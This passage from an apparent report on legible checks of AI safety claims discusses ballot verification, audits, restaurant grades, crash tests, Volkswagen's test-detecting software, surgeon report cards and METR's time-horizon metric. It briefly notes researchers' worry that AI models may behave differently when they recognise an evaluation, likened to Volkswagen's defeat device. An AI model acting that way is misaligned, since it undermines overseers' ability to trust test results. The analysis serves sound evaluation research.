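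| A spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 6.7% |
| A spoken reminder after the ballot printed | 56 | 14% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and a reminder that the paper is the official record | 13 | 38.5% |
| A list of candidates, and the question whether they had carefully reviewed each selection | 21 | 85.7% |

The sign had no effect, and 11 of the 30 people who walked up to it didn't notice it. Only the 85.7% result was clearly better than no help by the usual statistical standard, and it came from 21 people. The researchers also picked the names on the list at random, so voters may have been unusually careful because they were copying choices that weren't their own.

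A low reporting rate could mean that people can't spot errors or that they don't look. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, separated these explanations in a mock election with 108 people in the Houston area. Everyone got a list of candidates to vote for, and every printout had at least one wrong vote. Only 25 people examined the printout, but 19 of them noticed a change. Among voters reminded both on the screen and by a poll worker, 44% examined the printout, compared with 2% of those who got no reminder. A third of voters examined the printout when the ballot had five contests, but only 14% did when it had 40.

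People who choose to look are probably more careful than people who don't, so 19 out of 25 may be too high a figure for voters in general. In a later experiment, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (*Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, 2022) removed that choice by telling all 64 participants to find any differences between the printout and their votes. Participants could keep the list of candidates while they checked. They made four errors in 1,440 contests, an accuracy of 99.8%. Most of those contests were unaltered, which raises the score a little. The design implies that about 224 were altered, and participants missed three of those, so they still caught nearly 99% of the changes.

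So ordinary people can do this check almost perfectly, with no training, if someone tells them to and they have a list. The check took about a minute for five contests and nearly four minutes for 40.

Real voters rarely spend that long checking their printed ballots. *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) cites a study of a Tennessee polling place in 2018, where half the voters didn't look at the printout. The other half looked for an average of four seconds at a printout with 18 or more choices. In November 2020, observers watched more than 4,000 voters in 39 Georgia precincts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that 49% looked at their printed ballot for at least a second, and 19% for more than five seconds.

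But in a survey by CEIR, an American election research group, 90% of Georgia voters who had used the machines said they had double-checked the printout. The survey and the observers didn't cover exactly the same people, but that can hardly explain the 41-point gap. Asking people whether they check something is unreliable, so it is better to watch them.

A warning about the specific danger may work better than a general reminder. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) describes a test with a kiosk that issues credentials for online voting. When the kiosk misbehaved, 10% of users reported it, compared with 47% of users who had first watched a video about security.

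### How many alert voters it takes

When a fault affects many people, only one of them needs to report it, so a 6.6% reporting rate can be enough. Suppose a machine prints 50 wrong ballots and each affected voter has a 6.6% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − 0.066)⁵⁰, or about 97%. The 6.6% comes from only six people, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 3%. Even then, the chance of at least one report would be 78%.

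In the November 7, 2023 election in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, two contests asking whether a judge should keep their seat had been mislabeled by an employee of the county's voting machine manufacturer. If a voter chose "yes" for one judge and "no" for the other, the printout swapped the answers. Voters who gave both judges the same answer saw nothing odd. The polls opened at 7 a.m., and a county official received calls from two polling places at around 7:15, according to Armchair Lehigh Valley's article *In Norco, ‘clerical error’ reverses votes in ballot printouts*.

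The county's official tests in October missed the mistake because the testers tried only ballots with two yeses or two noes, according to a spokeswoman cited in Walker's *Voting machines in Northampton County printed ballots with errors* (2023). A few voters caught it in 15 minutes by reading their ballots.

Deliberate fraud would be harder to catch because it could be much rarer. Suppose an election has 100,000 voters and a margin of 0.5%, or 500 votes. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so an attacker needs 250 altered ballots to go uncorrected. If 6.6% of the affected voters report the error and correct their ballots, the attacker has to alter about 268, and about 18 people complain.

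Someone will almost certainly notice, but 18 complaints spread over 100 polling places may look like the usual few from confused voters. Bernhard and colleagues use this model to show why better checking makes such a large difference. More reports provide more evidence and also force the attacker to alter more ballots, which produces still more reports. If voters caught 86% of errors, at least one voter in 67 would complain, compared with fewer than one in 5,000 if they caught 6.6%.

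### Evidence that convinces other people

A voter who touched Jones and got a ballot marked Smith knows something went wrong but, as Appel and colleagues point out, can't prove it to anyone else. Because the ballot is secret, nobody else saw where the voter touched the screen. Filming the vote is illegal in most places. The screen typically no longer shows the choices by the time the paper comes out, and a hacked machine could change the screen to match the paper anyway. The poll worker has only the voter's word, and voters make mistakes. Five of the people in the Ann Arbor study who noticed the wrong vote thought they might have caused it themselves.

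The voter lacks transferable evidence, which is evidence that convinces people other than the one who found it. Appel and colleagues base two requirements for voting systems on this idea. A system is *contestable* if, whenever an error changes the outcome, the system can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is *defensible* if, whenever the reported outcome is correct, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is. Defensibility protects honest officials, because without it nobody can disprove a losing candidate's false claim that the machines were rigged.

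Officials can't rely on the number of voter complaints to decide when to act. Appel and colleagues imagine a voting machine that alters 5% of ballots, where one voter in ten checks their ballot and half of those who check an altered ballot notice the change. One voter in 400 would then ask for a new ballot. A single machine typically serves fewer than 300 people a day, so many machines would draw no complaints. If complaints from one voter in 400 were enough to cancel an election, a small group of voters could cancel any election they were about to lose by making false complaints.

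Counting complaints solves this only if officials know how many to expect from machines that work properly. Suppose 1% of voters normally ask for a new ballot, and rigged machines raise that to 1.3%. Officials would need 28,300 votes to distinguish the two rates while limiting both false alarms and missed fraud to 1%, according to the same paper. Most local contests have fewer votes than that, and nobody knows the normal rate so precisely.

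Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore are more hopeful. They cite an argument by the computer scientist Dan Wallach that one voter catching one error is enough, because it alerts the authorities to isolate and examine the machine. Appel and colleagues answer that an examination might reveal hacking but can never rule it out. Even if hacking were proved, there would be no record of what the voters had really chosen, and the only remedy would be a new election.

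The fault in Northampton County suggests that Wallach is right about ordinary mistakes. Anyone could reproduce it by voting "yes" on one judge and "no" on the other, so nobody had to rely on the first voters' reports. The pessimists have the better argument about an attacker who alters one ballot in 20 at random, because that would be harder to reproduce.

Chatbot users are better placed than voters in this respect because no secrecy rule stops them from checking. They can usually save a conversation, and other people can send the same request. However, a saved conversation can be faked, and the model may answer differently next time.

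Even in Northampton, voters could check only part of what mattered. The machines count votes by reading a barcode on the ballot, which voters can't read. The county and the manufacturer said that the barcodes were correct and that only the text was wrong. Voters had to take their word for it, though both had admitted a mistake that same day.

A reporter then checked the county's testing in another way. Walker (2024), in *Missing voting machine documents raise concern about Pa. county’s testing processes*, describes requesting the October test records and spending nearly 14 hours going through four boxes of them. More than 150 documents or sets of documents were missing, and the county could later find only three. No checklist had a machine's serial number on it. On one checklist the inspector had answered "no" to every question, which would mean that the machine had failed everything, and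 nobody could say which machine it was. The county couldn't prove it had tested its machines properly, although the records didn't show that any machine had miscounted. Finding this out took patience but no knowledge of computer science. The evidence was transferable because anyone else could look in the same boxes. The county changed its checklists before the next election.

### Checking a sample by hand

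Voters who read the printout can check their own ballot, but not whether officials counted everyone's ballots correctly. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) defines these as separate goals. Individual verifiability lets voters check that officials collected their ballot, and universal verifiability lets anyone check that the outcome matches the ballots collected.

The usual tool for checking the count is a risk-limiting audit, in which people examine a random sample of the paper ballots by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a limit of 5%, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting an outcome that the machines got wrong.

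*MERGE* (2024), a proposal for voting at remote locations, describes what observers see in such an audit. They get a list of all the ballots and the machine's record of the votes. They watch officials choose a starting number, or seed, for the program that picks the sample. Officials often roll dice in public to choose it, so nobody can know in advance which ballots the program will pick. The observers then check that officials pull the right ballots and that the marks on the paper match the machine's record. If the sample gives strong enough evidence for the reported winner, the audit stops. Otherwise it continues, if necessary until people have examined every ballot.

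The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose the reported margin is *m*, as a share of all ballots. Since each switched vote changes the margin by two, the machines can name the wrong winner only if they misread at least *m*/2 of the ballots. As with clean trials of an AI system, *n* randomly chosen ballots without an error rule out error rates above about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of *m*/2, the audit therefore needs

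*n* ≈ 3/(*m*/2) = 6/*m*

Appel and colleagues give a slightly higher figure for a real audit, about 7/*m* ballots, if the machine count is accurate and the ballots are well organized. That is 70 ballots for a margin of 10% and 700 for a margin of 1%. The number of voters hardly matters, so 700 ballots can be enough for a whole state.

Most of an election audit needs no expertise. Anyone can watch dice being rolled, find a numbered ballot in a box, and see which name is marked on it. The rule for when to stop checking ballots is harder to understand, and most observers have to take it on trust or ask someone who knows statistics. But a suspicious observer can understand the alternative, which is to count every ballot.

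In 2020, Joe Biden won Georgia by fewer than 12,000 votes out of about 5 million, a margin of roughly 0.24%. By the formula, an efficient audit might have needed only about 3,000 ballots, but the state counted every ballot by hand. The Carter Center (2021) calls this the largest hand tally of a race in US history. The Carter Center was the only nonpartisan organization with official permission to assess the audit, and its observers had the same access as party monitors. Party monitors are useful because each side has a motive to catch mistakes that favor the other.

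But the people counting had to rely on the printed text. Adler (2022) explains in *No Simple Answers* which faults this leaves undetected. If a machine prints the right name and the wrong barcode, voters can't see the problem, but an audit that reads the text very probably corrects the outcome. If the machine prints the wrong name as well, the audit will confirm the wrong vote, and only the voter could have caught the error. No one reported a misprinted ballot in Georgia that year, but this is only mildly reassuring because half the voters looked at theirs for less than a second.

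Appel and colleagues propose that most voters mark their ballots with a pen, so that voters make the record themselves and nobody has to notice that a machine has changed it. People who can't use a pen, for instance because of a disability, would still need the machines, but machines with fewer users are much harder to exploit. In Maryland, where most people vote by hand, only 1.8% of voters used a ballot-marking device. To overturn a margin of 0.5% there, an attacker would have to alter about 15% of the ballots the devices print. Bernhard and colleagues calculate that if voters caught just 6.7% of those errors, 1% of device users would complain. Voters in Ann Arbor caught almost exactly that share of errors without any help.

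## Grades and labels in other industries

A diner who sees an A in a restaurant window is relying on an inspector who has been in the kitchen, whereas a voter who reads a printed ballot sees the evidence directly. Grades and labels usually summarize someone else's check as a letter, a few stars or a short list, so that people can act on technical facts they couldn't assess themselves. Some work well, but others have misled the people who used them, and the most famous success turned out to be partly a coincidence.

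### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show viewers unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, which came out in 2003, tested what difference this made. They had the county's inspection results from 1996 to 1998, sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions for all of California. They found three effects:

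- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- Restaurants took in about 5% more with an A than with a B. Before the grades, revenue hadn't depended on hygiene scores at all.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

The hospital result mattered most because scores could have risen just because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could cost an owner money. More generous grading wouldn't reduce hospital admissions, so Jin and Leslie used the drop in admissions to argue that kitchens really had become cleaner.

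*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions then adopted grades. Officials or commentators cited the Los Angeles finding on illness in 61% of the adoption debates the paper identified. Ho and colleagues had believed the finding too. While designing a randomized trial of grades around Seattle, they noticed that foodborne hospital admissions vary so much by chance that even a 20% drop would be hard to detect. They then re-examined the Los Angeles case to find out why a drop had been so easy to detect there.

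Jin and Leslie compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, so that anything affecting the whole state would cancel out. This works only if Los Angeles, without the grades, would have changed in the same way as the rest of the state. Their comparison used hospital records starting in 1995. Ho and colleagues used hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and added the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law.

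The longer records show that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California just before the grades were introduced, and that it largely spared the north. The main source seems to have been one large egg ranch. Cases were already falling across the south by 1998, including in Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
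|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the year that Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades, illness cases fell by about 20% there and by about 41% in Orange County, which did not introduce them. Anyone who can read a table can see that these figures cast doubt on the finding that grades reduced illness, but somebody had to find the figures first, and nobody reexamined the finding for nearly 15 years.

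Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, repeating the original calculation as though the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. They found the same apparent effect in those counties, which had changed nothing. The original model also depended on the assumption that foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbors, the effect disappeared.

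Jin and Leslie (2019) reply that the decline holds relative to central and northern California, but they agree that it is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answer that San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, yet the supposed effect appears across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998, so the outbreak is a much better explanation.

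Ho and colleagues didn't reexamine the findings on scores and revenue, so customers probably did respond to the grades. But without the hospital result, there is less reason to think higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project still lists the fall in hospital admissions as a success, but it also mentions earlier research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York.

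Grades may still prevent illness. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a more recent study that supports this. Food Safety Magazine's *Displaying restaurant inspection grades linked to fewer foodborne illness outbreaks* covers a survey in which agencies that graded inspections reported 61% fewer outbreaks than agencies that didn't. The survey can't separate the effect of grades from the effects of other differences between the agencies, such as their budgets.

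There is better evidence that people use grades. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco in which the review site Yelp began showing hygiene scores. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert.

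### Crash tests

Car buyers in the United States can look up two sets of crash ratings. The government awards stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers pay for, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

One of the hardest tests run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is the small overlap test, introduced in 2012. Engineers crash a car into a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour so that only the driver's-side quarter of its front hits the barrier. This imitates a car clipping a tree or a utility pole, and the impact misses most of the structure that protects people in a head-on crash. The rating depends on how well the cabin holds its shape, the injury measurements from a dummy, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement (Mueller and Nolan, 2016, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*).

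A buyer can use the result without understanding how the test works. Every car in the test hits the same barrier at the same speed, the four grades are in plain English, and the institute doesn't sell cars. It also compares its ratings with deaths on the road. According to IIHS (2025), drivers of cars rated good in its original side test are 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. For the original moderate overlap test, which used 40% of the car's width, the figure is 46% in head-on crashes between similar vehicles. For the small overlap test it is only 12%, measured over all frontal crashes. A good rating therefore goes with a larger drop in the risk of death in some tests than in others, which a buyer wouldn't guess from the word "good".

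Most models did badly at first in the IIHS small overlap test, but manufacturers responded quickly. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating (IIHS, 2017).

But the institute had tested only the driver's side, reasoning that cars always have a driver but not always a passenger. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. On the passenger side, one would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, the passenger side caved in up to 13 inches further than the driver's side had, and the door came open.

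Looking under the bumper wouldn't have helped much. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on each side, but the Subaru Forester looked the same on both and still got only a marginal result. The institute thinks Subaru probably used a stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side alone.

IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more cars sooner, so this wasn't cheating, and drivers were safer. But a buyer who thought "good" covered the whole front seat was wrong about the passenger side. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

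The institute also repeated its older moderate overlap test on the passenger side of two of the SUVs, and both did well. It attributes this to manufacturers selling the same models in countries where the driver sits on the right and testers crash that side. No other organization ran the small overlap test, so no tester had given manufacturers a reason to strengthen the passenger side for that kind of crash. IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*.

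### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen went much further when, from about 2009, it sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. In these tests, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds without turning the steering wheel. The software detected these conditions from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the time the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

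The SUVs that IIHS tested protected their drivers, as the rating implied. The Volkswagens, however, met the emissions limit only during official tests, so repeating those tests would not have exposed the problem. Researchers worry that AI models may similarly behave differently when they recognize an evaluation.

A small team at West Virginia University exposed the cars' high emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had hired the team to measure diesel cars in ordinary driving, expecting models sold in America to do well. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in the back of three cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted up to 35 times the limit and another up to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

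California's regulators then ran their own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 what the software did. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

No driver could have discovered this without equipment, because nitrogen oxides at those levels are invisible. But the researchers used a car, which anyone can borrow or rent, and a test that the software wasn't written to recognize, so they didn't need Volkswagen's permission, its software or its test records.

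### Report cards for surgeons

In December 1990 New York State began publishing the death rates of patients who had heart bypass surgery at each hospital. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates in November of that year. The figures were meant to help patients find the best surgeons and to make the others improve.

A surgical death rate is easy to understand, but it depends on which patients get the operation. Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients with milder heart disease and 100 with severe disease. If it operates on everyone, two of the milder patients and ten of the severe ones die, a death rate of 6%. If it turns the severe patients away, its surgical death rate falls to 2%, but 20 of the patients it turned away die.

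| | Operates on everyone | Operates only on milder patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among surgery patients | 12 of 200 | 2 of 100 |
| Published death rate | 6% | 2% |
| Deaths among all 200 patients | 12 | 22 |

The published rate falls by two-thirds while the number of deaths nearly doubles.

Both states tried to prevent this with risk adjustment, which compares a surgeon's results with those expected for patients of the same age and condition. But a surgeon who examines a patient learns things that aren't in the state's database, which may list two patients as diabetic when one is far sicker. Surgeons who performed few operations also had reason to fear that one or two unlucky deaths would ruin their ranking.

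In a survey of heart surgeons, 63% said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites this survey and checks for the behavior in national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. Surgeons couldn't select heart attack patients, who usually go straight to a hospital regardless of the effect on its statistics. The study therefore compared heart attack patients with bypass patients, and New York and Pennsylvania with other states. It measured how ill patients were by their hospital use in the previous year.

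After the report cards came out, bypass patients in the two states were roughly 4% to 5% healthier than the trend elsewhere would predict, but heart attack patients were not healthier than predicted. A heart attack patient's chance of bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and the whole increase was among people who had not been in the hospital the year before. Sicker patients got no more bypass surgery and less angioplasty, the main alternative.

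The report cards also had a benefit, because teaching hospitals, which are probably better at difficult cases, treated a sicker group of patients than before. But overall, costs rose and outcomes got worse. Readmissions for heart failure rose by about half a percentage point. The average death rate may have risen by 0.45 percentage points from 33%, but the statistical evidence for that is weak. The harm fell mainly on sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

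Other researchers had found dramatic improvements in New York, but they had mostly looked only at patients whom surgeons had chosen to operate on. The data of Dranove and colleagues cover just two states and end in 1994, so they can't show whether hospitals improved later. Still, anyone reading a success rate should ask which cases it includes. An AI company that chooses which test results to publish can raise its average without improving its model.

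### App privacy labels

An inspector, a testing body or a state agency issues each of the grades above, but app developers supply the information in Apple's privacy labels themselves. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, and it shows their answers on the download page.

In 2022, Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared Apple's privacy labels with the behavior of 1,759 iPhone apps. Of the apps that declared they collected no data, about 80% contained tracking software, and more than two-thirds contacted a known tracking company's servers as soon as someone opened them. Contacting a server doesn't prove that an app broke Apple's rules, which exempt some kinds of collection. But a user who chose one of these apps to avoid tracking would probably feel cheated. They couldn't have seen the traffic without special software.

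### When disclosure works

Two well-known accounts draw opposite lessons from cases like these. In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 policies that require organizations to publish specific facts. They accept that many such policies fail, but argue that disclosure works when users get information they can act on while making a decision, users change what they do, and the organization then changes as the policy intended. Their model case was restaurant grading, for which they relied only on evidence from Los Angeles, as Ho and colleagues point out.

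The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider call mandatory disclosure a "spectacular failure." They argue that most people neither understand the flood of information nor find it useful. An American taking out a home loan, for instance, may face 50 disclosure forms. Even they once called the Los Angeles grades an "emblem of simplification," though they later questioned the 20% figure.

Both sides agree that long documents don't help ordinary readers, so neither would expect the 200-page system card to help them. They disagree about whether simplifying the information solves the problem. The crash ratings are the best evidence that it can, since manufacturers redesigned cars and drivers of better-rated cars die less often. But surgeons responded to the simple numbers in their report cards by changing which patients they operated on, which is the best evidence that simplifying isn't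 enough. Fung, Graham and Weil's account allows for this, because it says a policy works only if the organization changes in the intended way, but that is hard to predict before the policy starts.

Grades and labels have had modest effects in other industries. Ho and colleagues cite research in which report cards only minimally improved patients' choice of nursing homes. In another study they cite, school grades affected house prices at first, but the effect shrank as people saw how much the grades fluctuated. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe the typical disclosure more accurately, but Fung, Graham and Weil are more useful to someone designing one.

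### Disclosure about AI training data

Some lawmakers now require a kind of label for AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) find three gaps between such rules and their goals. Daniel Ho, who led the restaurant reanalysis, is a co-author.

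The *specification gap* is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. For example, if a developer discloses in a summary that its training data includes "personal information", people still can't tell whether their own details were used. To find out, they would need to submit a name or a document and get a yes or no, and no current policy requires developers to offer this.

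The *enforcement gap* is the difference between requiring companies to disclose information and being able to make them do so truthfully. Shen and colleagues base their warning about it on food labels, which AI researchers often cite as a model. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The government later stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

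California's law doesn't assign an agency to enforce it, and the state law that probably applies caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Fines for breaking the EU act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer in California who admits to using copyrighted training data could also face a lawsuit that costs much more than the penalty. Regulators would struggle to verify a summary of the training data by testing the finished model, since a model can learn from a text without repeating it.

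The *impact gap* remains even if the information is right. Readers may not understand it, or may have no alternative, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to get in trouble for declaring too much than too little. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from.

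Shen and colleagues reach these conclusions by comparing laws with their goals and with the history of other labels. They haven't measured how AI disclosures affect readers or developers, and they cover training data, not safety tests. But the same gaps are easy to find in safety claims, such as the specification gap in a risk rating as vague as "low". Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else.

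### The conditions these cases support

| Condition for a useful grade or label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People see it while choosing, and have something else to choose | Restaurants |
| Someone compares the grades with real outcomes | Crash ratings, restaurants |
| Outsiders can change the test without the company's help | Volkswagen, crash ratings |
| Those who get the grades can't pick easy cases | Surgery |
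| Someone checks what companies declare about themselves | Privacy labels, food labels |

The first and fourth conditions each rest on a single example. The one about easy cases is still convincing, because the incentive is obvious and most of the surgeons in the survey admitted to acting on it. The evidence on choice comes from diners, who can walk to the next restaurant, so it may not apply to people whose employer or government picks an AI system for them.

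Outsiders caught Volkswagen by testing its cars on public roads, which anyone could do. The ability of outsiders to vary the test may be the hardest condition to meet for AI. They can vary it for a model that is open to the public, but for a restricted one such as Mythos 5.1, they can do so only if the company gives them access.

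## Simple measures of AI safety

Several organizations publish figures that try to do for AI what crash ratings do for cars. METR reports how long a task a model can complete, the UK AI Security Institute reports how long experts need to break a model's safeguards, and two indexes score the companies themselves. All of them aim to be legible metrics, meaning measures that a non-expert can grasp without training. A reader can put five questions to any such figure:

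- Is the unit familiar? Most people know what an hour is, but not what 0.58 on a virology benchmark means.
- What is the denominator? Ten failures in 20 attempts and ten in a million are very different results.
- What is the comparison? It could be last year's model, a rival's model or a human.
- Who measured it? A company has an interest in its own score.
- How much does it cost to game? Carmakers could earn a good crash rating by strengthening one side of the car, and surgeons could lower their death rates by turning away the sickest patients.

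The first three questions help readers understand a figure, and the last two help them decide whether to believe it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. There are good answers to the first two questions for this figure, but Anthropic did the counting itself.

### The length of task a model can do

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known simple measure in AI. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that METR predicts a model has a 50% chance of completing.

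METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, to do each task while being timed. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR had no valid human times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

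Next, a model attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a human time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best match the passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the curve gives these predictions:

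| Time the task takes a human | Model's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

Someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time would have to stick to tasks of no more than about 70 minutes, though headlines usually give only the 12-hour figure for the same model. For 99%, the same curve gives 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. The curve also fits easy tasks badly, since models occasionally fail at things that should be trivial.

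### How precise the horizon is

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, puts Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but adds that she doesn't take the specific number literally. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 test tasks take a human that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

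METR added longer tasks in its November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

At that pace, the two ends of the Opus 4.6 interval are about 13 months of progress apart. The interval is so wide mainly because a different set of tasks could have given a very different answer. In a March note on its method, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the set and which a developer could in principle train a model on. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while those of other recent models changed by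 only 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop occurred because the model is good at the kind of optimization problem found in a few of them.

The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' guesses within a factor of four. METR had also just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that made the curves too shallow and so inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

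The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The slope would change if METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test that.

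Even correctly measured doublings don't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

### What the horizon leaves out

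A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, though it is often misread as how long the model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% describes success across tasks of that length as a group, and the odds on a single task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again won't help a user whose task is one the model always fails.

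The humans in METR's comparison start each task without knowing the project, a disadvantage experienced employees don't have, so METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. A model with an 8-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. The tasks also cover little outside software and related fields.

OpenAI's published figures on its own staff's work show how large the difference can be. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents can complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, whereas METR's tasks give about a week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates on METR's scale are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He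 had to infer METR's values for these models from a separate index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. I would be surprised if the inference explained the whole gap, and METR itself had warned that models do worse on messier tasks.

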